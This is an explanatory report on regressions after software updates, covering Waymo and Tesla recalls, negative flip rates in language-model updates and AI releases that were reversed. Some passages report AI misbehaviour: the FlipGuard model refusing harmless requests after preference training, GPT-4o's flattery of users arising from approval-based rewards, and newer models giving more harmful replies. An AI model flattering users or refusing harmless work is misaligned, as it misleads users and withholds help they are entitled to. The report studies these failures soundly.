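| Waymo, May 2026 (26E026) | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater | Car drove into a flooded road | 3,791 | Driving limits the same day; no final repair when filed | Yes, according to Koopman |
| Waymo, June 2026 (26E035) | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 incidents | 3,871 | 79 | Yes |
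| Waymo, November 2026 (26E086) | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents | 4,488 | No repair yet | |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Collision | 4,488 | Finished November 6; collision date not published | Too early to know |

Waymo's other two recalls, in 2024 and 2025, concerned a utility pole and then gates, chains and similar barriers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has also filed several recalls, including one in December 2025 for 332 vehicles that could cross the center line near intersections.

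One of Waymo's first six recalls arguably led to a repeat recall, and NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy for another failed. Six recalls are too few to tell whether Waymo's rate is worse than the roughly one in ten for vehicle software in general.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars drove past school buses because a software update introduced a fault. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After the update, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus could conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

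Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on September 22. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On October 30 a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and Waymo extended it to the whole fleet in steps between November 5 and 17. Of the 56 days from the first known case to the end of the rollout, noticing the fault, diagnosing it and deciding what to do took 38, and delivery took 12. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

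NHTSA opened the inquiry *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) on October 17 because of media reports. It told Waymo that one of its cars had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus.

Waymo's software correction made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo thought this was enough. It declined a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

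Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not order recalls, describes one case. On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

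In that case the software correction may well have worked. The car stopped, and there is no sign in the available account that it moved off to clear the way for anyone. The mistake came through the remote assistant. A child crossing the road faces the same danger either way, but an engineer who tested only for the fault in the recall report would have found nothing wrong.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was supposed to be complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents isn't public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

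NHTSA's statement that most of the violations came after the update shows that the update didn't end them, but not whether it reduced them. The period after the update was longer. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known event, and from then to the end of March was about 19 weeks. Even if the update had halved the weekly number of violations, most of them would still have come after it. Fleet growth and school holidays also make the two periods harder to compare.

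The August release may not explain all the earlier violations either. The Austin school district had videos of 20 violations, going back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Most Waymo cars didn't have the new software until mid-September.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried three responses to freeway closures. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had better ways of tracking closures and responding to them. These were operational changes rather than new driving software.

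A month later, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Better information about planned closures might have helped, but some of the cars also failed to recognize the construction zone, and others prioritized avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The Next Web reported that one rider thought they were going to die, and Waymo offered three free rides.

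Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day. Between June 16 and 29, it installed software that recognizes construction zones better, weighs them more heavily against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. That was 79 days after the first event in Phoenix, although the cars spent much of that time off the freeways.

The incidents began again about three months later. Waymo counted eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which involved a collision or injury. Rivers reports that in a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and filed a recall, though it had no software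 remedy ready.

The November recall could count as a repeat of the June one, depending on how broadly one defines the fault. The June recall was about construction zones and the November one is about closed lanes, which Waymo says its cars enter only in unusual circumstances, but a lane closed for construction fits both descriptions. Treating every new combination of cones, signs and traffic as a new fault would make it impossible to conclude that an earlier remedy had failed.

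Taking the cars off the freeway worked immediately, as does any limit on where they drive. After a Waymo car drove into floodwater on April 20, the company restricted driving near flood-prone, faster roads the same day. These limits cut exposure time almost to zero without repairing the fault. A company that owns its fleet can impose them overnight, though it loses some service. Koopman objects that such limits can miss places where the fault occurs.

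### Did the Autopilot remedy change anything?

Nearly every car in Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023 eventually received the remedy, but less than five months after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA began to doubt that the remedy worked.

Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla agreed in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its remedy made the warnings larger and, in the Model 3 and Model Y, moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would temporarily lose access to the system. The remedy also added a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, with one pull of the stalk.

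NHTSA gave three reasons for its new inquiry, which Electrek (2024) quoted: cars with the remedy had crashed, the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns, and part of the remedy worked only if the owner chose it. That part, the single pull, wasn't the default in updated cars, and drivers could turn it off again, as IoT World Today explained.

The most direct evidence is the test result: with the camera that watches the driver covered, NHTSA could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The update may still have had an effect in ordinary use, when the camera can see the driver. But the recall was meant for drivers who want to stop paying attention, and they can cover the camera.

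The crashes are harder to interpret. NHTSA asked about 20 that had happened among the two million cars since the remedy, but it's impossible to tell whether the crash rate rose or fell without knowing how many miles the cars drove on Autopilot before and after. Tesla had also sent out other updates since then, and the agency asked what effect those had. When a company changes its software every few weeks, even a real improvement is hard to attribute to one remedy.

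NHTSA put these questions to Tesla in a letter dated May 6, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA particularly wanted to know how Tesla had used evidence about human behavior to test the remedy. That was the right question, because the fault lay in how people used the system, and testing the code alone could not show whether the remedy worked. Koopman told Fortune that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion since.

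### False braking in October 2021

Tesla repaired an earlier fault much faster. On October 23, 2021, it released version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system that some owners were testing on public roads. Drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked hard with nothing in front of them. Within hours, Tesla stopped the release and began returning cars to version 10.2.

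A corrected version, 10.3.1, followed within about two days. Tesla recalled all 11,704 cars, although all but 17 already had the correction by October 29. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Musk wrote at the time that Tesla had a public beta because a company can't test every hardware configuration in all conditions by itself. That is true, but the beta also involved other drivers on the road, who hadn't agreed to take part.

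This regression was easy to deal with for two reasons. Drivers noticed it at once because their cars braked unnecessarily. It also had one definite cause, which was in ordinary code rather than the learned software the system depended on. Communication between two chips in the car's computer broke down, giving the system wrong speeds for objects around it. Engineers could reproduce the breakdown, correct it and check that it had stopped.

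### Why learned behavior is harder to repair

When a programmer writes a wrong rule, someone can find the line, change it and work out which situations the change affects. A neural network has no such line, and its handling of school buses depends on the same weights as its handling of delivery vans and fire engines. The fault is a pattern of situations that the network mishandles, and nobody has a complete list of them.

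Engineers can collect the situations in which the car failed, add similar ones to the training data, retrain and test again. The trouble is knowing when to stop. Suppose that a repaired car still fails in a fraction f of its encounters with stopped school buses, and that engineers test it in n encounters chosen at random. The chance that it passes them all is:

chance of passing every test = (1 − f)ⁿ

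Software that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Passing all 300 therefore makes a failure rate above 1 percent unlikely, but doesn't rule out a rate just below it. In general, n passes with no failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If a fleet met 1,000 stopped school buses a day, its software could pass all 300 tests and still commit nearly ten violations a day. To bring the limit down to one violation a day, the engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

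Even that assumes the tests resemble what the cars will meet. Engineers tend to build tests from known failures, which are a poor sample of the unknown ones. Tests based on the autumn's school-bus incidents would probably have included cars that moved off to clear the way, but might not have included a remote assistant giving the wrong answer. Similarly, Waymo's cars failed in different ways in Phoenix, where they drove past signs, and in the Bay Area, where they drove between cones.

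Retraining can also cause regressions, and some of these faults arise because two reasonable aims conflict. Waymo had good reason to want its cars to avoid blocking buses and to swerve away from hazards on a freeway. Each correction shifted the balance toward the other aim. If a correction goes too far, the car sits in front of a fire engine or brakes too late for debris, so there is no clear point at which this kind of repair is complete.

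Some faults in the table are different. It isn't clear from NHTSA's reports which parts of Waymo's software are learned and which are hand-written. The software may rank one aim above another by an ordinary rule, which Waymo can correct quickly. But the rule acts on what the learned parts perceive and predict, so even a correct rule gives the wrong result when the car doesn't recognize a construction zone.

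Rare failures will also occur more often as the fleet grows. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, more than four times its current number.

### Fleet learning and crash rates

The companies' best reply is that these faults are exceptions to a very good record. Fleet learning uses what every car encounters to train the next version for all of them. If it works, each incident makes the whole fleet a little safer, and the total number of crashes should matter more than any one fault.

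Waymo now says that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that, at the time of the school-bus recall, the company claimed 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury. If both figures for serious crashes measure the same thing, Waymo's rate fell from 9 percent of the human rate to 5 percent in less than a year, a drop of almost half. Fleet learning should produce a drop like this, but so could a change in where the cars drive, or chance, because serious crashes are rare.

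These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on which human drivers and roads it chooses as a benchmark. The closest to an outside check is a 2024 study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers did. Insurance claims are harder for a company to shape than its own crash reports, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it is weaker evidence than a fully independent study of the same size would be.

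If Waymo's cars are anywhere near as safe as their crash record suggests, grounding the whole fleet for every fault would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. Limiting the cars to roads where the fault can't occur is better, and Waymo eventually did that on freeways.

But a low crash rate is weak evidence that a particular repair worked. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or either freeway fault, so those incidents don't appear in its crash rate. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petition about Tesla's robotaxis that NHTSA is still evaluating, likewise lists four reports of speeding and no crashes. A car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody, so the fault appears in injury statistics only after it has injured a child.

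A comparison with human drivers also does not test fleet learning. Waymo's cars could be much safer than people because they don't drink, text or fall asleep, even if half of their updates made them slightly worse. A better test would compare successive versions of the software on the same roads, counting near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes. Waymo's engineers did something like this in October 2025, when they saw more cars passing school buses and traced the increase to an August release.

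## What a new version of a language model gets wrong that the old one got right

Comparing successive versions is much easier with language models than with cars, because researchers can put the same questions to both versions and mark the answers. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right:

negative flip rate = questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all questions the old version got right

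Suppose a company tests two versions on 1,000 questions and accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version gets 40 of the 800 questions that the old version answered correctly wrong, so the negative flip rate is 5 percent. It also corrects 90 of the old version's mistakes. The rise in accuracy gives only the difference between those two numbers. The same five-point rise could come from no new mistakes and 50 corrections, or from 150 new mistakes and 200 corrections.

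The new version's overall error rate is a useful benchmark for the flip rate. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the new one would get 15 percent of the 800 questions the old one got right wrong, or 120. It got only 40 of them wrong, so it kept most of what the old version could do.

Some papers, including *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026), divide by all cases, which would make the rate in this example 4 percent. In Zhang's results, after one kind of training to make a model decline unanswerable questions about images, its accuracy on 5,626 answerable ones fell by only 0.37 percentage points, because 41 corrected answers offset most of the 62 lost ones.

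### Five updates on six benchmarks

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures negative flips in five updates to models with public weights. A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. The models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and came out between 2023 and 2025. The table gives negative flips as a share of the old version's correct answers. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming tasks.

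| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

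Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in each of the five updates. Mistral's new version failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old version had solved, yet its accuracy on that test rose by 1.8 points.

Much of the variation comes from the difficulty of the tests. Qwen 3 lost 29.3 percent of its predecessor's correct answers on MMLU-Pro and only 2.6 percent on GSM8K. But it got roughly 56 percent of all MMLU-Pro questions wrong and 6 percent of GSM8K questions, so on both tests the share lost was about half the overall error rate. On GPQA, an extreme case, the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so many of the old version's correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the new version would repeat only by chance.

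The leading models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on tests like these, which limits how many correct answers an update can turn wrong. If accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent, the flip rate can't exceed 3.2 percent. The table is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem in today's best chatbots, but it is better evidence that even large improvements bring new errors. Gemma's accuracy on MATH rose by 32 points, yet the new version failed more than one in six of the problems the old one had solved.

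Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might help a company predict which answers an update will change from right to wrong, before its users find out. The signals included the new version's confidence in its answer and the change in an answer's probability from the old version to the new. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On harder math and on programming, the change in probability often added useful information, but not for every update. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

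Calculating those scores also requires knowing which questions the old version got right. A company rarely knows this for live requests, and without it the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. That makes it hard to decide which requests to send back to the old version. The programming results are uncertain because each update lost only 10 to 17 correct answers on HumanEval.

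On the multiple-choice tests, the questions that only the new version got wrong tended to be ones that the old version had answered with low confidence. This link was weaker for math and weakest for programming, so a test set made up only of such low-confidence questions would miss many regressions.

### The same prompt with a newer model

Many companies build products on another company's model. They write and test a prompt, then keep using it when the developer releases a new version. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied how these updates affect one such product, an automatic judge of search results. The model grades a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. A grade counts as correct if it exactly matches a human assessor's.

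The table gives results for three upgrades under one fixed prompt. Each pair of agreement figures comes from two sets of searches, from 2019 and 2020. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Upgrade | Exact agreement before | Exact agreement after | Correct grades lost, as a share of all grades | As a share of earlier correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8%, 58.8% | 54.1%, 62.0% | 5.7% | About 11% |
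| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0%, 23.8% | 35.9%, 40.7% | 6.7% | About 29% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8%, 60.3% | 35.6%, 38.7% | 28.0% | About 48% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 5.7, 6.7 and 28.0 percent as shares of the grades that the older model got right, but the figures are consistent only if they are shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58 percent of the passages correctly. If the newer model had got 28 percent of those wrong, agreement would have fallen by at most 16 points, but it fell by about 21.

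The Gemini and Llama upgrades improved average agreement but also got many grades wrong that the older versions had got right. For Llama, a developer who looked only at the large improvement in average agreement would have missed that more than a quarter of the previously correct grades were now wrong.

GPT-5 Mini's sharp drop in agreement with the human grades probably doesn't reflect a loss of ability. Its grades had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ones on the 2019 searches, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o Mini, and on the 2020 searches the correlation hardly changed. The newer model seems to have ranked the passages similarly but used the four grades differently. With another prompt, which made the models answer a list of questions about each passage, agreement on the 2019 searches rose from 39.0 to 45.1 percent, so rewriting the prompt might recover much of the loss. Until then, a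 product that kept only passages graded 2 or higher could start returning quite different results.

Smaller updates lost fewer correct grades. Google released Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash within about three and a half months, and the step from 3.7 to 3.8 lost correct grades in only 2.3 percent of cases under the simpler prompt. Some of those losses may be noise. Average agreement barely moved across three runs of the Gemini Flash models, but individual grades could still have changed between runs.

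Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the older and newer models' written reasoning in thousands of regressions within the Gemini Flash family to find out why grades changed. Under the simpler prompt, it attributed 31 percent of the regressions to fixation on one keyword or detail. Under the list of questions, it classified 18 percent as cases where the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. These explanations are tentative because one of the models under study sorted the regressions and the researchers checked only 50 by hand.

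### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

A grade from 0 to 3 is easy to check. Most prompts ask for something less exact, and the people who write them rely on the model to supply what they leave out. A travel company might ask for friendly advice and never mention visas, because the model already brings them up.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task. The researchers then measured how often three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 met each requirement, whether or not the prompt stated it.

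The newer version met a requirement less often in 22.9 percent of cases. Each case is one requirement under one prompt across one update, so this is not a negative flip rate. Some of the declines were small and may be noise, so the large ones are stronger evidence. Compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. GPT-4o's August 2024 version, for example, was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

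Regressions can be hard to catch because developers usually test for the behavior they asked for. If the old version had a useful habit they never wrote down, the new version can lose it without failing any test.

Stating every requirement in the prompt is only a partial fix, because models can follow each one less reliably when there are many. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85 percent when the prompt stated 19. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them whenever the model or the prompt changes.

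### Why retraining has side effects

A code patch usually changes a few specific lines, but retraining a language model changes weights that serve many unrelated tasks. Training meant to improve how well a model writes code can also change how it lays out travel advice, and nobody can tell that by reading the changed weights.

Small shifts in the weights matter because many answers score only slightly higher than an alternative. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain this for programs that label images. The program scores every label and picks the highest. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If a photograph of a wolf scores 5.1 for "wolf" and 5.0 for "husky", lowering the "wolf" score by 0.2 turns a right answer into a wrong one. Teaching the program new labels makes this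 more likely, because fitting more labels into the same space shrinks the margins.

A language model uses scores to choose each word. One different word early in a calculation can change everything that follows, which may partly explain why confidence predicts flips between versions less well in math and programming.

The last stage of training a chatbot, in which the model learns from human preferences, also makes it fail at some requests it used to handle well. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gave good examples when someone asked for the toughest questions in the world. After preference training, it tended to avoid a direct answer, because it had learned to refuse dangerous questions and became too cautious with harmless ones.

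*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), a study of search systems, allows a rough comparison between a small edit and a trained replacement. The baseline was a standard formula that finds passages by matching words. It found a relevant passage for 1,600 questions in one set. Changing one setting in the formula lost 20 or 23 of those successes, depending on the setting, while replacing the formula with a trained neural network lost between 63 and 97. The networks were still far better overall, because they also found passages for more than 1,100 questions on which the formula had failed. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because replacing one kind of system with another is a bigger step than retraining the same model.

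### Training for fewer lost answers

Most methods for reducing flips use the old model as a second teacher. The new model learns from its usual data, but training also pulls it toward the old model's answers where the old model did better. The main difficulty is preserving the old model's good answers without preserving its mistakes.

To protect the margins of old labels, Ricci and colleagues give the new labels a bonus score during training, so the model has to learn the old ones more thoroughly to overcome it. They remove the bonus afterwards. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, this reduced flips from 9.15 percent of cases to about 6 percent. One variant did so with no loss of overall accuracy, while another raised the overall error rate by 1.2 points. The method requires training an extra model to use as a reference for the new labels. An older approach, averaging the answers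 of several models, also reduces flips but requires more computation for every answer.

Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights for one task. The adapter learns to imitate the new model where its own predictions are right and the old model where they are wrong. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut flips by 40 percent on a test of language understanding and raised accuracy. It worked much less well when the new version was far better than the old. In one such update, flips on a math test fell by 2 percent and accuracy fell by 3 points. The method also needs separate training for every task, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not test it on updates that change how the model splits text into pieces. They warn that it might carry the old model's biases into the new one.

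FlipGuard applies the same idea to preference training by penalizing departures from the old model only where the new one seems to be doing worse. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as one of their judges. In one test on summaries, the share of responses it rated worse than the old model's fell from 48 to 23 percent. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and safety, that share fell only from 32 to 28 percent, and the share it rated better fell from 50 to 44 percent, so the method gave up some improvements to avoid losses.

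Another option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and filter its answers. Zhang wanted a model to decline unanswerable questions about images. Ordinary training made it decline 87 percent of them but lost 140 correct answers to answerable questions. A filter that could only replace an answer with "none of the above" lost eight, after Zhang had set its threshold on separate test cases. However, the filter declined only 74 percent of the unanswerable questions and couldn't correct any other mistakes, whereas training corrected 33. With its default threshold, the same filter lost 298 correct answers, so setting the threshold carefully mattered more than choosing a filter.

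Irankhah and Arif kept the old search formula running beside the new network and merged their results. With one network, this reduced the lost searches from 97 to 23 but also lowered the net gain from 1,177 searches to 873. On another set of questions, merging reduced losses and raised the net gain.

None of these experiments used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones. A company that wants to remove a bad habit also has reason to be careful with such methods, because if the test for "doing worse" has the same bias that produced the habit, training will pull the new model back toward that habit.

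### Safety from one version to the next

A new version can also be less safe than the old one. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave two generations of four model families the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to draw out harmful replies. Human raters scored the replies. GPT-5 gave harmful replies more often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did so less often than their predecessors.

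The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful reply, so part of the increase may be a side effect of being more helpful. The increase counts replies with any harmful content, however mild. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12 between the two rounds, and a change in their strictness could have affected the comparison. The results are good evidence that safety scores move in both directions, but weaker evidence that the newer GPT and Claude models are more dangerous.

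*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall across Google's Gemma models. Automated attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2, and least often against Gemma 4.

Other evidence suggests more stability. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that rates of refusals and harmful replies vary less between generations of one family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 6.6 to 8.6 percent, and both versions almost never produced unsafe content. That comparison used one set of prompts about toxic language, while the 726 prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. How much a family changes between versions can depend on the kind of request.

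An update can also make a model much safer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve replies to people in distress, and reports that 65 to 80 percent fewer replies fell short of its standards. OpenAI ran these tests itself and tested the behavior it set out to improve, so the results are better evidence that the update improved that behavior than that it made nothing else worse.

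Companies have also had to replace their safety tests as models improved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the safety report for that model, recent models pass the standard test for disallowed content almost perfectly, so it no longer detects small changes. OpenAI now uses harder examples drawn from real conversations. Reports are also difficult to compare over time because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* compares the new model with the latest versions of earlier ones, whose scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. To see how much a model changed after its release, a reader has to find the earlier report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* avoids some of this difficulty by publishing safety test results with an update to a model already in ChatGPT. OpenAI runs those tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way.

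### How much harm the lost answers do

In Sheng and Lu's table, all five updated models got some questions wrong on each of the six tests that their old versions had got right. For a retrained language model, the chance of at least one regression (p in the harm model) is therefore close to 1. The decision to update depends on whether the new errors do more harm than the corrections prevent.

In the example of 1,000 questions, the new version loses 40 answers that the old one got right and corrects 90 that it got wrong. The update does more good than harm if the average lost answer does less than 2.25 times as much harm as the average corrected answer prevents. A benchmark counts these changes but doesn't measure their severity, so a wrong date in a history question and a wrong dose of medicine each count as one flip. The update could easily meet the condition if the lost answers were trivia,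 but a few wrong doses among them could make it do far more harm than good.

Benchmarks also give every question the same weight, while people use a model most for what it does well. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users learn what a model can do and adjust to it, even to its mistakes. An accountant who has seen a model add up invoices correctly for months may have stopped checking. A new error in those sums could do more harm than an old error the accountant knew to look for. Because users adjust to specific mistakes, replacing one wrong answer with another can also cause trouble, although it isn't a negative flip.

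Some flips do no harm because someone or something catches the error first. For example, a programmer may run the code and see it fail. In Irankhah and Arif's experiment, only some of the lost searches led to a worse final answer.

Testing on real requests comes closer to measuring harm in use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took people's conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labeled the new replies for disallowed content. This method weights each kind of request by how often people make it, which no fixed benchmark does. However, OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-5.5* that the mix of requests changes over time and that it can't fully recreate the conditions of the original conversations. The test also finds only faults the software has a label for, and it can't show what anyone would have done after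 reading the reply.

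## Faulty updates that AI companies shipped and reversed

None of the tests that could block the release of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o measured flattery. The safety tests mostly covered what a malicious user could get the model to do and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then released the update to ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

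### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Late in training, a set of reward signals scores a model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked like an improvement on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

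The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update because the trial had gone well, and later called that decision wrong. The trial was very unlikely to catch this fault because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause it.

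User feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27, three days after the release began. The prompt change and rollback took about two more days.

The rollback removed one bad version but did not fix the underlying tendency toward flattery. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for users of its free and Go plans, partly to reduce "overly flattering language", according to the company notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

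In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The new version was meant to improve the length of responses, but an automatic monitor detected more responses with flagged content. Software could count flagged content because OpenAI had already defined it, whereas the company had no such count for flattery in April.

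Two months later, OpenAI replaced its older ChatGPT models with GPT-5 almost overnight. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that a broken "autoswitcher" sent prompts to the wrong version of the new model and that users were angry at losing the old ones. About a week later, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

### Claude's server faults in August 2025

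That same month, Anthropic made its Claude models worse without changing their weights. On August 25, it rolled out new inference software, which runs the models. Claude Opus 4.1 then gave some users less intelligent or malformed answers and had trouble using tools. The fault lasted from 17:30 UTC that day to 02:00 on August 28, according to the company's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put this at 56.5 hours. Anthropic told the public about the fault on August 29, 39 hours after Opus 4.1 had recovered. By then it had found the same fault in the older Opus 4.

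Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. One has the same dates as the Opus 4.1 incident and is probably the same fault. In this fault, a wrong server setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. It also affected another model, Sonnet 4, for eight days.

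The longest fault began on August 5, when some Sonnet 4 requests started going to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

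A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, and that fault now degraded Claude Haiku 3.5. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported similar problems with Opus 3.

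Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a release to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

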